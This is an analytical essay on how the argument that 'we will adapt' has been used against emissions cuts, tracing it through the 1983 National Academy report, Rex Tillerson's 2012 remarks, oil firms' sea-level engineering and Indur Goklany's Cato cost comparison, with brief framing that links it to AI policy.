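# "We will adapt" as an argument against restriction, in climate policy and in AI policy

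## Cutting emissions, adapting to warming, and how the two came to be opposed

Societies have two main ways of dealing with human-caused global warming. Mitigation means limiting warming by cutting greenhouse-gas emissions or removing the gases from the atmosphere, as when a power company replaces a coal plant with wind turbines. Adaptation means changing how people live and build so that a given amount of warming does less harm, as when a coastal city raises its sea wall. Adaptation can also make use of a change in climate. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of a new wheat variety bred for the new conditions.

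Most people who work on climate policy want both to cut emissions and to adapt to warming. Since about 1980, however, some scientists, economists and businesspeople have treated the prospect of adaptation as a reason not to cut emissions much. Some people now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, saying that society should adjust to powerful AI systems, or regulate what people do with them, without restricting their development. The climate argument is older and has a record long enough to test.

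### Who pays and who benefits

Keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air in Ohio reduces warming in both Ohio and Bangladesh, and most of the benefit arrives decades later. The country that pays for the cut therefore gets only a small share of the benefit, and every country has a reason to let others go first. Those who pay for adaptation are usually the ones who benefit. A city that builds a sea wall is protected as soon as it is built, and it needs no treaty. This advantage explains much of adaptation's appeal to people who doubt that governments will ever agree on cuts.

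Adaptation is also unequal. A flood wall in Rotterdam does not protect Dhaka. The National Academies' *Climate Change Policy* describes the United States as better prepared for warming than "less well-endowed countries" because of its wealth, expertise and range of climate zones. "We will adapt" may therefore be true of the person who says it but false of people elsewhere who emitted very little. A rich country that adapts without cutting emissions protects itself but leaves part of the damage from its emissions to people who had no say. A worldwide total of costs and benefits does not show this unless someone also tracks who bears the costs and who gets the benefits.

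### What adaptation does to the value of a cut

The argument for adapting is partly sound, because adaptation reduces the gain from cutting emissions. Suppose unchecked warming would do damage of 100, in some unit of money, and a cut in emissions would halve it. The cut gains 50. If people first build sea walls that remove 40% of the damage at any level of warming, damage is 60 without the cut and 30 with it, so the cut gains only 30. In general, if unchecked damage is D, adaptation removes a share a of it, and the cut removes a share m of the rest, the cut gains m × (1 − a) × D. This gain shrinks as adaptation increases, but it reaches zero only if adaptation removes all the damage.

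The fall in the cut's value from 50 to 30 changes the decision only if the cut costs between 30 and 50. Below that range the cut is worth making even with the walls, and above it the cut isn't worth making even without them. Anyone who says that adaptation removes the case for cutting emissions therefore has to show that the cost lies in that range. Cutting emissions also reduces the value of the walls, from 40 to 20. Counting adaptation first favors it, because this credits the walls with the full 40 and the cut with only 30.

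Economists call two things substitutes when having one lowers the value of the other, and complements when having one raises it. Mitigation and adaptation are substitutes in the example because the walls work equally well at every level of warming. They can also compete for the same budget, whatever their physical effects. They become complements when protection works up to a certain height or speed of change and fails beyond it. Suppose the sea overtops the walls without an emissions cut, so they stop no damage, but with the cut they still stop 40% of it. Damage is then 100 without the cut and 30 with it, so the cut reduces damage by 70, more than it did without walls. With these numbers, walls make the cut more valuable if they stop less than 20% of the damage from unchecked warming, and less valuable if they stop more.

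Adaptation is also limited by losses that no spending on it can prevent, such as the extinction of a species. If these losses make up 30 of the 100 in damage, walls that remove 40% of the rest prevent 28. Cutting emissions then prevents 36 of the remaining 72. The two measures are still substitutes, but adaptation weakens the case for cutting emissions by less.

| Case | Damage without the cut | Damage with the cut | Gain from the cut |
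|---|---|---|---|
| No walls | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Walls stop 40% at any level of warming | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Walls stop 40% after a cut, nothing without one | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Walls stop 40%, but 30 of the damage is beyond protection | 72 | 36 | 36 |

Much of the disagreement about adaptation is therefore about which row of the table is correct. The calculations also depend on how heavily one discounts later harms. The oceanographer Roger Revelle made the point about speed at a 1982 workshop on sea level. If the West Antarctic ice sheet broke up over several hundred years, he said, "we could no doubt adapt", but a significant rise within a century or less could be a real problem. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) quotes his remark from the papers of the committee whose history it tells. That committee produced the report that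 did most to set adaptation against prevention in American policy.

### The 1983 report

The idea was already in circulation by February 1980, when Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich explained at a meeting why he thought regulation of emissions was unlikely and adaptation was the most likely path. The meeting's papers appeared as *Climatic Constraints and Human Activities*, a volume from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. Another contributor, Jesse Ausubel, would soon draft the central chapter of the American report.

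That report grew out of an energy crisis. In July 1979 President Carter proposed to spend $88 billion on making liquid fuel from coal and oil shale. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald and other scientists objected that these fuels would release more carbon dioxide than the fuels then in use. Congress passed the programme in 1980, and in the same law asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the effects of rising carbon dioxide, including the economic and social ones. The Academy gave the work to a committee led by William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The committee published its report, *Changing Climate*, in October 1983.

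The book ran to nearly 500 pages, with separately authored chapters and a 90-page synthesis issued in the whole committee's name. Several chapters made the danger seem more distant. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe attached probabilities to different paths of future emissions, because they thought that considering a path without asking how likely it was would be "a formula for frustration". In their average case, carbon dioxide reached double its earlier level around 2070, compared with 2035 under the commonly assumed growth rate. Revelle expected the sea to rise about 70 centimetres in a century, compared with earlier estimates of 144 to 217 centimetres. Paul Waggoner expected little harm to American farming, apart from a possible shortage of irrigation water.

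Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, wrote the chapter on welfare and policy by himself. He planned for it to cover the growth in population and wealth that would produce so much carbon dioxide, sea defences ("what is protectable and what is not"), migration, and governments' options. He stressed that the world might be very different in fifty or a hundred years, with different problems. An earlier panel he chaired had argued for patience: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." When the committee discussed his chapter in March 1982, its members agreed that "talk about mitigation is premature".

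The committee recommended research, including research on alternative fuels, and no near-term change in energy policy. It also suggested that it might be easier to start with greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. Nierenberg's preface called for "concern, but not panic", but the executive summary warned that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined."

### The charge and the defence

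Twenty-five years later, in "From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss" (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of understating the problem. By their account, scientists in 1980 were moving towards agreement that society should limit carbon dioxide. Nierenberg thought the problem minor and believed people could adapt to whatever came, so he shaped the synthesis around the economists' views and played down those of the physical scientists on his committee. The historians also suggested that his conservative politics had played a part. They quoted the report's judgment that adaptation would probably be the more economical course.

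Nierenberg and colleagues replied in 2010. The first author, Nicolas Nierenberg, is the chairman's son, which is a reason to check the reply against the documents it quotes. Those documents support it on several points. The suggestion that the elder Nierenberg owed the chairmanship to his work for Ronald Reagan does not fit the dates. The Academy's climate board asked him to lead its carbon dioxide work about a year before Reagan's election and formally appointed him two months before it. Economists sat on the committee because Congress had asked about economic effects. Oreskes and colleagues had also quoted Nierenberg as writing in 1978 that carbon dioxide was "not particularly different from others that have been dealt with". In the fuller text, the neighbouring sentences are about the poor record of climate forecasting, not how much harm warming would do.

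The evidence on whether Nierenberg overrode his colleagues is less clear. He wrote in the preface that all members could "wholeheartedly and responsibly endorse" the synthesis and that no major dissents had emerged, but he is the one accused of overriding them. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, supported his account in a 2007 e-mail to Oreskes. Perry recalled that Ausubel had written the synthesis with some editing by Nierenberg, and said he himself would never have let the report go forward over an explicit objection. Perry was remembering events from 24 years earlier in which he had taken part, though the minutes support his account on the points they cover. All but two of the outside reviewers thought the draft's balance was about right. One of the two, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that it gave an impression of "let's cool it", and the other wanted it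 to do more to dispel extreme fears. The Scripps archive holds neither the exact draft that the reviewers saw nor the committee's answer to them, so nobody can trace what their comments changed.

Nierenberg and colleagues offer a weak defence when they argue that the chapters could hardly agree or conflict because each had its own topic. Chapters on different topics can still conflict, as they would if a policy chapter placed the harm beyond the lifetimes of present decision-makers and a scientific chapter placed it sooner. Nierenberg and colleagues argue more convincingly that Oreskes and colleagues cited no evidence that the physical scientists expected the harm sooner.

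What scientists agreed on at the time is also disputed. In 1977 a panel chaired by Revelle wrote in the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations* that, if further work substantiated the danger, "it may be necessary to reverse the trend in consumption of fossil fuels". In 1979 the meteorologist Verner Suomi wrote in the foreword to a report for the National Research Council, the Academy's working arm, that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Some readers have taken this as a call to act. The defenders answer that Suomi proposed no policy, and that a group of physicists including MacDonald and Nierenberg concluded the same year that it was too early for far-reaching measures. They are right that Suomi proposed no policy, but his reason for worry challenges Schelling's case for patience. Suomi wrote that the ocean is a heavy flywheel in the climate system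 and can be expected to slow the change people observe. If so, a society that waits to learn from what it observes will learn late, with more warming already on the way.

The strongest evidence that the committee was in the mainstream is that more alarmed contemporaries also turned to adaptation. In 1983, two days before *Changing Climate* appeared, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a study that forecast more than 5°C of warming by 2100. The study found only one effective policy, a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000. It estimated that the ban would reduce the warming from 5°C to 3.5°C, but judged it economically and politically impossible and recommended more research on adapting to a warmer climate.

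The record does not establish that Nierenberg deliberately distorted his colleagues' findings. It does support the more modest claim, which his defenders hardly contest, that the committee saw a serious danger and advised the country to study it and wait. How others used that advice is a separate matter. Nierenberg and colleagues themselves recount that the Reagan administration disliked the EPA study and held up *Changing Climate* as proof that the study was overblown.

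The sentence "we will adapt" can be a forecast, a priority or a tactic. Meyer-Abich's 1980 version was a forecast that governments would probably not regulate, so people would end up adjusting. As a priority, it is a judgement that money does more good spent on protection than on prevention, and someone who sincerely holds that view should want the protection funded. As a tactic, it is one of the arguments that researchers now call discourses of delay, in which the speaker accepts that humans cause warming but the argument serves to justify little or slow action on emissions. The wording may be identical in all three cases, so one has to look at what else a speaker does, in climate policy or in AI policy, to tell which one the speaker means.

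## Oil executives who called warming an engineering problem

On 27 June 2012 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of the oil company ExxonMobil, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy institute in New York. He talked mostly about shale, arguing that new drilling methods had released so much oil and gas that North America could soon count on a secure supply. He said the remaining obstacles were political, because activists "manufacture fear" in a public that understands little science or engineering. He said little about warming until an audience member asked. The transcript in the Council's *CEO Speaker Series* includes the full exchange.

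### The question and the answer

The questioner, David Fenton, asked what Tillerson would do about carbon dioxide. Fenton said that if the world burned all the reserves Tillerson had just described, the seas would rise and food prices would "go crazy", and that nobody yet had a way to remove the gas from the air.

Tillerson began with the climate models, which ExxonMobil had worked on with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for more than 20 years. He thought they were "not particularly good". They could not represent clouds or aerosols, the fine airborne particles that affect how much the planet warms. He said more carbon dioxide would "have a warming impact", but it was very hard to predict how large that impact would be, and therefore how dire the consequences.

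He said forecasts of sea level were "all over the map", but he believed the consequences were manageable on a reasonable reading. He called for more policy effort on adaptation. He asked what people would want to do if the sea rose four or six inches, and said, "We have spent our entire existence adapting, OK? So we will adapt to this." If changing weather moved crop-growing areas, he said, "we'll adapt to that. It's an engineering problem, and it has engineering solutions." He did not accept the "fear factor" of people who said "we just have to stop this".

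"It" refers to adapting, which in context means moving farm production and protecting coasts. Tillerson was not predicting that engineers would shade the planet from the sun, as EconoSpeak's blog post *T. Rex* (2016) also points out. He touched on emissions only when he said that people had to "be efficient" and "manage it". He called adaptation "the other side of the engineering solution".

Press versions blurred this. The Portland Press Herald and Common Dreams (2012) both quoted Tillerson as saying "there will be an engineering solution", which sounds like a promise that somebody will invent one. *Exxon CEO*, an Associated Press story by Fahey (2012), ran under a headline about the Earth adapting, though Tillerson had spoken of human beings. The Council's text is a rush transcript and may also contain errors.

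Alan Murray, who chaired the session, then asked whether warming was one of the top five challenges of his daughter's generation or was "way overblown". Tillerson answered, "No, I think it's a great challenge", but added that it was a question of priorities and that he thought poverty more pressing. He said that billions of people lacked reliable, affordable electricity, that some cooked over animal dung, and that giving them fossil fuels would save "millions upon millions of lives". Hulac and Chemnick (2016), in *For Tillerson, climate change is an 'engineering problem'*, reported only the "no" from his answer, and presented it as his reply to whether warming was the greatest challenge of his generation.

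### The case at its strongest

Uncertainty about how severe warming will be can be a reason to prefer adaptation. A city can raise its sea wall in stages and stop when the sea stops rising, while a country that cuts emissions has to pay decades before anyone knows how much harm the cuts prevented. If the warming turns out to be small, the city will have wasted less. Schelling had made a similar case for patience.

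The argument about poverty is that restricting emissions can also do harm. Smoke from dung fires harms people now, whereas most of the benefit of an emissions cut comes later. If climate policy makes fuel more expensive for the poorest households, it harms people who are worse off than those it protects. Energy also makes people richer, and richer people can better afford stronger houses and irrigation. Tillerson put the point more bluntly to ExxonMobil's shareholders in 2013, asking what good it was to save the planet "if humanity suffers".

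He also spoke from an engineer's experience of risk. Engineers seldom eliminate a danger, but reduce it until most people can accept what remains, as drivers accept the risk of a crash. His example was the Canadian oil sands, where an older plant had to refine bitumen, a heavy tar, before ordinary refineries could refine it again. Tillerson told his technologists to find a way to avoid the extra step, which used a great deal of energy, and they did. Someone with that history may see a call to stop using a resource as giving up before engineers have tried to solve the problem.

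### The replies

Ronald Prinn, who directed MIT's Center for Global Change Science, gave the most direct reply on uncertainty. Tillerson had cited MIT's modelling, and Prinn answered that the models were good enough to show that cutting emissions lowered the risks, and that nobody could wait for perfect forecasts. *Exxon-Mobil CEO Downplays the Global Warming Threat* (dana1981, 2012) includes his reply. It was posted on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts people who publicly dispute mainstream findings on warming or the case for cutting emissions. The post adds that uncertainty runs in both directions. Tillerson's example was a sea-level rise of four to six inches, but the forecasts he called "all over the map" included rises of more than a metre by 2100.

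Below the post, a reader quoted the summary of a 2011 paper by Prinn and colleagues, which projected warming of 1.8 to 7.0°C between 2000 and 2100. That range is wide enough to support Tillerson's complaint about precision, but it is wide partly because the projections assume different levels of future emissions, which people can choose.

*EconoSpeak* objects that engineering solutions depend on the predictions Tillerson had just dismissed. The objection is too strong, because engineers can build for the worst plausible case without a precise forecast. But poor forecasts still make adaptation more expensive, since a wall built for a metre of sea-level rise costs far more than one built for six inches. Building in stages instead works only if the sea rises slowly enough for construction to keep up.

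The most damaging reply to Tillerson's remark about crops came from Erika Spanger of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In *Rex Tillerson and "We'll Adapt" to Climate Change*, Spanger (2017) asked who "we" were and pointed to the severe drought then affecting southern and eastern Africa, where many farming households were thought to have no seed for the new season. If the land suited to a crop shifts northwards over decades, a grain company can buy from the new area. But a farmer who eats what she grows has one plot, few savings and often no right to land elsewhere, and the new area may lie across a border. Such a farmer could go hungry even if world harvests held steady. Spanger also wanted the oil industry to help pay for adaptation, a demand that American cities and states have taken to court.

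The argument from poverty also has a gap. Tillerson's point about dung fires supports letting poor countries burn more fuel for a time, but it isn't a reason for rich countries to avoid deep cuts. The Skeptical Science post adds that poor people's electricity need not come from fossil fuels.

Critics also disputed the relative costs. Steve Coll, who had just published a book on ExxonMobil, told the Associated Press that adapting might cost far more than cutting emissions, since "moving entire cities would be very expensive". Nordhaus, who had co-written a chapter of the 1983 report, later estimated that waiting fifty years to act would cost $4.1 trillion, a figure quoted in the Skeptical Science post. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about distant harms, but this one supported acting early, and it came from an economist whom contrarians liked to cite.

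A commenter on the same post asked why, if people could adapt to a much hotter world, they could not adapt to an economy without carbon. The transcript gives some reason to ask this. Tillerson said that there are always technological solutions to the risks of producing oil and gas. When someone asked about electric cars, he said that batteries had seen no fundamental breakthrough and that none was close. He did expect hybrid cars to spread, and he credited the switch from coal to gas with much of the almost 8% fall in US emissions since 2006. Still, he was most confident in engineers when their work left demand for oil and gas intact. Dennis Clare, who advises developing countries on climate, told Hulac and Chemnick that the fossil fuel industry prefers adaptation because it requires "less changing from them and more changing from others". The industry's interest in the argument is a reason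 to check it, but does not show that it is wrong.

### From Raymond to the carbon tax

Tillerson's predecessor, Lee Raymond, had reached a similar conclusion by disputing the science. In *Energy*, a speech to the World Petroleum Congress in Beijing, Raymond (1997) addressed governments that would meet in Kyoto two months later to negotiate binding emissions cuts. He said that satellites showed no warming since the late 1970s and that only 4% of the carbon dioxide entering the atmosphere came from human activity. The 4% figure is misleading because natural sinks absorb about as much as natural sources emit, so the human share accumulates. He also said that whether governments acted then or 20 years later was highly unlikely to make a significant difference to temperatures in the mid-21st century. The ocean does delay warming, but Suomi, who had warned of this in 1979, saw the delay as a reason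 not to wait.

Much of the rest of what Raymond said reappears in Tillerson's 2012 answer. Both men distrusted the models and put poverty ahead of climate. Raymond told his hosts that developing countries' most pressing environmental problems came from poverty and that these countries would need more fossil fuel. He questioned whether warming was happening at all and never mentioned adaptation, whereas Tillerson conceded the warming and relied on adaptation instead. Tillerson later wavered. In 2013 he told the television interviewer Charlie Rose that the main causes of climate change were still uncertain. At his Senate hearing in January 2017, as nominee for secretary of state, he said that the consequences could be "serious enough that action should be taken", as Fortune (2017) reported.

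Tillerson had, however, spoken in favor of one policy to cut emissions, a carbon tax. In a January 2009 speech at the Woodrow Wilson International Center in Washington, published as *Strengthening global energy security*, he called the tax "more direct", more transparent and more effective than cap-and-trade, in which a government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. He said the government could collect the tax under the existing tax code and cut income or other taxes by the same amount. He also said it would spare businesses from swings in permit prices and could set one standard for all nations. ExxonMobil repeated the preference in two releases, *Energy & Environmental Security Require Integrated Policy Solutions* and, that October, *Global Energy Solutions Require New Technology & Free Markets, Says Tillerson* (2009).

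How far this committed the company is disputed. Robert Bradley, a free-market writer, first thought Tillerson had endorsed a carbon tax. After reading the speech, he concluded in *Upon Further Review* (2009) that Tillerson had preferred a tax to cap-and-trade without calling for either. Bradley's blog, MasterResource, later described the tax as a lesser evil that had let the company fight cap-and-trade hard. It also estimated that a $50-a-ton tax would add about 45 cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline.

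Tillerson's wording mostly fits Bradley's reading, since he said only that the tax "should be considered" and praised it by comparison with a rival policy. The wording doesn't prove bad faith, because many economists who want a price on carbon also prefer a tax. But Tillerson didn't mention the tax when Fenton asked him in 2012 what he was going to do about emissions, which was an obvious chance to bring it up if he regarded it as his policy.

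### Raising the platforms

By the 1990s oil companies were adapting to rising seas. The Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015), an investigation with Columbia University's journalism school, compared the companies' engineering documents with their lobbying. Shell announced in 1989 that it would raise a $3 billion North Sea gas platform, designed to stand 30 metres above the water, by a metre or two because of rising seas. In 1996 Mobil's engineers allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise over the 25-year life of the Sable gas project off Nova Scotia. A year later Mobil advertised in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

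Exxon, Mobil and Shell also supported the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against emissions rules. In a 1995 statement, the coalition said that most scientists questioned predictions of dangerous melting in Greenland or Antarctica. The year before, engineers for the Europipe, a gas pipeline to Germany in which Exxon and Shell held shares, had called climate change a "most uncertain parameter" and recommended designing for it anyway. Jerving, Jennings and colleagues (2015) found that Exxon was considering warming in its planning for the Canadian Arctic when its board told a shareholder in 1990 that the facts about warming were too unclear to justify a plan to cut the company's emissions.

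ExxonMobil's spokesman, Alan Jeffers, said there was "nothing inconsistent" in managing possible risks while speaking publicly about the limits of the science. William O'Keefe, a former chairman of the coalition, said companies always consider a range of outcomes before investing billions. There is some support for this defence. Mobil's figure of half a metre in 25 years is almost three times the pace Revelle expected in 1983, so it looks more like a safety margin than a forecast. Regulators also influenced some of the designs. The Europipe engineers included their protections partly to win approval from the German authorities, and Mobil's consultant prepared its assessment for the Canadian government.

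The designs undermine the advertisement's reasoning, though they don't prove that executives privately believed the forecasts they disputed in public. Mobil told governments that uncertainty was a reason not to act, even though its own engineers treated an uncertain threat as a reason to spend money in advance. The companies could answer that raising a deck is cheap and cutting emissions is costly, and O'Keefe did say that mandatory cuts would certainly cause unemployment and higher energy prices. But they could make that argument about cost without casting doubt on the science.

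### Chris Wright's side effect

In 2025 an executive from the same industry became US energy secretary. Chris Wright had run Liberty Energy, a hydraulic fracturing company, before the Senate confirmed him on 3 February, according to DeSmog's *Chris Wright*. Five weeks later, at CERAWeek, an annual energy conference in Houston, he rejected the labels "climate denier" and "climate skeptic" and called himself a "climate realist". He said the administration would treat climate change as "a side effect of building the modern world".

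In a longer extract from Bryce's *Chris Wright*, Wright supported the phrase by saying that people had raised the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air by 50% in the process of more than doubling life expectancy and lifting millions out of poverty. In saying so, he conceded the human cause that Raymond had played down in Beijing. Wright called warming a trade-off and said that climate policies had trade-offs too. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) reports that he called the previous administration's response a cure "far more destructive than the disease". In July he made the case again in *The Economist*, under a headline calling climate change "a by-product of progress, not an existential crisis" (Wright 2025, *Energy Secretary*, the version on his department's website).

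Tillerson had at least asked for more policy effort on adaptation. In these passages Wright only implies that people will have to adapt, by treating warming as a side effect and the cures as worse. The benefits he cites are also in the past, whereas policy concerns the next power station. Coal and oil may have been worth their side effects in 1950, when there were few substitutes, but that doesn't mean the next tonne is worth its side effects now. For his argument to apply today, Wright has to show that the substitutes still fall short. ProPublica reported that he told the Houston audience there was "simply no physical way" for wind, solar and batteries to replace the many uses of natural gas. That may be true of some industrial uses, but it is little help in estimating how much gas cleaner sources could replace.

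Wright, whose department also issued a contested report on climate science in 2025, has since gone further. In a September 2025 interview quoted by MasterResource, he called the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries set their own emissions targets, "silly". He said that reaching net zero by 2050 was impossible and that even moving in that direction made everyone poorer. *Energy Secretary Attacks Offshore Wind and Dismisses Climate Change*, a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that he also called climate change "not incredibly important" and defended the administration's decision to block a nearly finished $6.2 billion wind farm off Rhode Island, arguing that offshore wind raises electricity prices. Most of the construction money had already been spent, so the remaining cost of finishing the farm mattered more than the average cost of offshore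 wind. Someone whose main concern was plentiful, affordable energy would want to weigh that remaining cost before stopping the work.

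## Free-market think tanks that argued for adaptation instead of emissions cuts

Tillerson told his audience that poverty was more pressing than warming, but he gave no figures to show that emissions cuts were the worse use of money. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, had published such figures in 2008, in Indur Goklany's *What to Do about Climate Change*. Goklany took most of his data from two sources that supporters of emissions cuts also used. One was the "fast-track assessment", a set of studies that the British government sponsored. The other was the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change by Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank. Goklany thought both exaggerated the harm from warming, but he argued that even if they were right, cutting emissions was a poor way to help the people warming would hurt most.

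### Goklany's calculation

Goklany began with four scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Each combines assumptions about population, growth and technology with the emissions that would follow without climate policy. For each scenario, the fast-track studies estimated how many people would be at risk from hunger and coastal flooding in 2085, with and without warming. The malaria study estimated only the change that warming would cause, so Goklany took his malaria figures from an earlier assessment based on a single older scenario and adjusted them to each scenario's population and warming. He converted these figures into deaths by assuming that deaths rise in proportion to the number of people at risk. The table gives his results for three of the scenarios, with incomes in 1990 dollars.

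| | Richest and warmest (A1FI) | Poorest (A2) | Coolest (B1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming from 1990 to 2085 | 4.0°C | 3.3°C | 2.1°C |
| Deaths in 2085 from causes other than warming | 2,067,000 | 6,012,000 | 2,010,000 |
| Extra deaths from warming | 237,000 | 282,000 | 92,000 |
| Income per person in developing countries in 2100, ignoring warming | $66,500 | $11,000 | $40,200 |
| The same after losses from warming | $43,092 | $8,365 | $36,300 |

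Warming causes about 10% of the deaths in the warmest scenario and about 4% in the others, so stopping all warming after 1990 would leave at least 90% of the deaths. Goklany assumed that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries, would reduce warming by 7% by 2085. In the warmest scenario, that would save 21,000 lives in 2085. He put the treaty's cost at $165 billion a year or more.

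Goklany compared this with what he called "focused adaptation", programmes that address the whole of each problem, whatever its cause. A UN project had estimated that $3 billion a year for bed nets, insecticide and better treatment could cut malaria deaths by 75%. Goklany tripled this to $9 billion to allow for population growth. He added $15 billion to halve hunger and $10 billion for coastal defences, for a total of $34 billion a year. In the warmest scenario, he expected these programmes to prevent 1.48 million deaths in 2085, 64% of the total. That comes to about $23,000 per life saved, compared with almost $8 million under Kyoto. The calculation is crude because it divides costs for about 2010 to 2015 by deaths prevented in 2085, but the gap is very wide.

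The gap is so wide because a bed net protects a child from malaria whether or not warming brought the mosquito, while an emissions cut can prevent only the cases that warming adds. The net also works immediately, so Goklany thought his ranking would hold at any discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future benefits. He added that emissions cuts prevent warming's good effects too. In the warmest scenario, warming reduced the number of people short of water by 1.19 billion. Shortage here means less than 1,000 cubic metres per person a year, so the figure doesn't show whether the extra water arrives in the growing season or in a flood.

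Finally, Goklany estimated how warming would affect wealth. He applied one of the Stern Review's most pessimistic figures, a loss of 35.2% of income, to the warmest scenario in 2100. For the other scenarios he assumed that losses rise with the square of the warming, so the loss at T degrees of warming is 35.2% × (T/4)². After these losses, people in developing countries were still richer in the warmest scenario than in the coolest, and far richer than in 1990, when their average income was $875. He concluded that governments should aim to maximise wealth rather than minimise emissions. He called it "verging on immoral" to shift resources from today's urgent problems to the possible problems of richer people later.

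Goklany supported emissions cuts that cost nothing on balance, and research to make later cuts cheaper. He also wanted governments to monitor the effects of warming and change their priorities if the harm came faster or was worse than expected.

### Growth, severity and the money

Governments are not choosing between a rich, warm world and a poorer, cool one. The scenarios differ in population, technology and trade as well as emissions, so the warmest one isn't rich simply because it burns more fuel. The IPCC's set also included a scenario called A1T, with similar growth but mostly non-fossil energy and much less warming. An emissions cut is worthwhile if a given world gains more from it than it costs. By Goklany's formula, holding warming in the richest scenario to 2°C would reduce the loss from 35.2% to 8.8%, a gain of about a quarter of people's income in 2100. He used the 35.2% only for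 the sake of argument and thought it far too high, but his ranking of the scenarios doesn't show that the cut would cost more than it gains.

His assumption about growth also conflicts with his count of deaths. Malaria accounts for about 1.75 million of the 2.3 million deaths in the warmest scenario. Goklany also wrote that malaria practically disappears once a country's yearly income passes $3,100 per person, and that few if any countries should be below that level by 2085. If he is right, most of the deaths that focused adaptation is supposed to prevent in 2085 would not happen even without it. That would leave about 550,000 deaths, more than a quarter of them caused by warming.

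Goklany acknowledged that his method overstated deaths because it ignored the effect of rising wealth. He assumed that it overstated deaths from warming and from other causes equally, but removing malaria changes the proportions. Growth would presumably reduce hunger too, which supports his view that richer societies cope better. The case for a malaria programme is much stronger when it rests on helping people alive now. He cited 1.12 million malaria deaths in 2001, and bed nets to prevent such deaths would have been worth buying regardless of emissions policy.

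The results also depend on how severe warming becomes. Like the fast-track studies, Goklany left out unlikely but catastrophic outcomes, such as the melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. The hunger figures assume that extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow. He acknowledged that without this effect, in the warmest scenario, warming would put more people at risk of hunger than all other causes combined, though he thought this unlikely. Suomi's warning that the ocean delays warming is a problem for Goklany's proposal to monitor and adjust, because governments would see the harm late. Goklany used the same delay to argue against emissions cuts, because their benefits take decades to arrive.

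Money not spent on emissions cuts would not necessarily go to the poor. Goklany took his cost estimates for fighting malaria and hunger from a UN plan that relied heavily on aid, but he referred to the "sorry track record of external aid". He argued that even if such a plan achieved only 20% of its targets, it would do more good than cutting emissions. His figures support this for deaths, since a fifth of 1.48 million is 296,000, more than the 237,000 that stopping all warming would prevent. But he didn't say in any of his six recommendations who would pay the $34 billion.

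The economics blog Marginal Revolution noticed the gap within weeks. In *What to do about climate change?* (2008), it called Goklany's study "intelligent throughout" but asked who was "now obliged to push for anti-malarial foreign aid", Cato or Goklany. It also asked why anyone had to choose between malaria aid and emissions cuts. If the revenue from a carbon tax is used to cut other taxes, the tax takes no money from a malaria budget.

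Goklany's evidence therefore supports the claim that a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible soon should buy bed nets before paying for emissions cuts. It doesn't show that a power company should keep emitting for free, because the company wouldn't spend the money on bed nets.

### Lawson and the wider network

Nigel Lawson, a former British chancellor of the exchequer, made a similar argument in *An Appeal to Reason*, also published in 2008. He cited IPCC figures, which he read as meaning that people in developing countries would be about 8.5 times as well off in a century as they were then, instead of 9.5 times. He thought it unreasonable to ask the present generation for large sacrifices to prevent that loss, and said people should adapt. The figures are averages, so they could change little even if a country lost its farmland. The loss also looks small because it is compared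 with growth that is itself an assumption. In 2009 Lawson founded the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a London think tank that opposed costly emissions cuts.

Other institutes repeated Goklany's conclusions, sometimes more strongly than he had. The National Center for Policy Analysis cited his studies and said that the world was "much better off adapting". In Canada, Ross McKitrick (2023), an economist writing for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, called mitigation "a costly failure". He suggested that supporters of climate policy avoided discussing adaptation because they feared it might work. He argued that if adaptation removed most of the damage, there would be less reason to give up fossil fuels.

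The same people often write for several institutes. In *Shifting climate policy focus*, an analyst at Canada's Fraser Institute called for more emphasis on adaptation and traced his view to a paper he wrote in 1998 for the Reason Foundation in California. Goklany also worked in government, as a policy analyst at the US Interior Department. In 2020 the *New York Times* reported that he had inserted misleading statements about climate science into the department's reports, including claims that extra carbon dioxide was beneficial.

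Some of these institutes received oil money. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes their views, found in 2007 that ExxonMobil had given almost $16 million to 43 organisations between 1998 and 2005. About $2 million of it went to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group in Washington. Lawson's foundation did not name its donors, but said it took no money from energy companies. Donations show who found an argument useful, but not whether its author believed it or would have written something else without the money.

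Think tanks argued for adaptation while they were still disputing warming, not only after losing that argument. Goklany published on adaptation in 1995. In 2006 CEI ran television advertisements praising carbon dioxide with the slogan "They call it pollution. We call it life." Cato published Goklany's study in February 2008, then a year later bought newspaper advertisements in which scientists said that there had been no net warming for over a decade. Cato's use of both arguments doesn't make Goklany insincere, since a think tank's authors may disagree. Its online journal, Cato Unbound, also invited Joseph Romm, a physicist who wanted rapid emissions cuts, to debate him in 2008. But an institute that uses both arguments can oppose emissions cuts whatever scientists find about warming.

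Jerry Taylor, whom Goklany thanked for reviewing his study, left the Cato Institute in 2014, founded the Niskanen Center and turned to arguing for a carbon tax. He named the center after William Niskanen, a former Cato chairman. MasterResource called adaptation the right option and objected that Niskanen had preferred it too.

### The Energy Department's report

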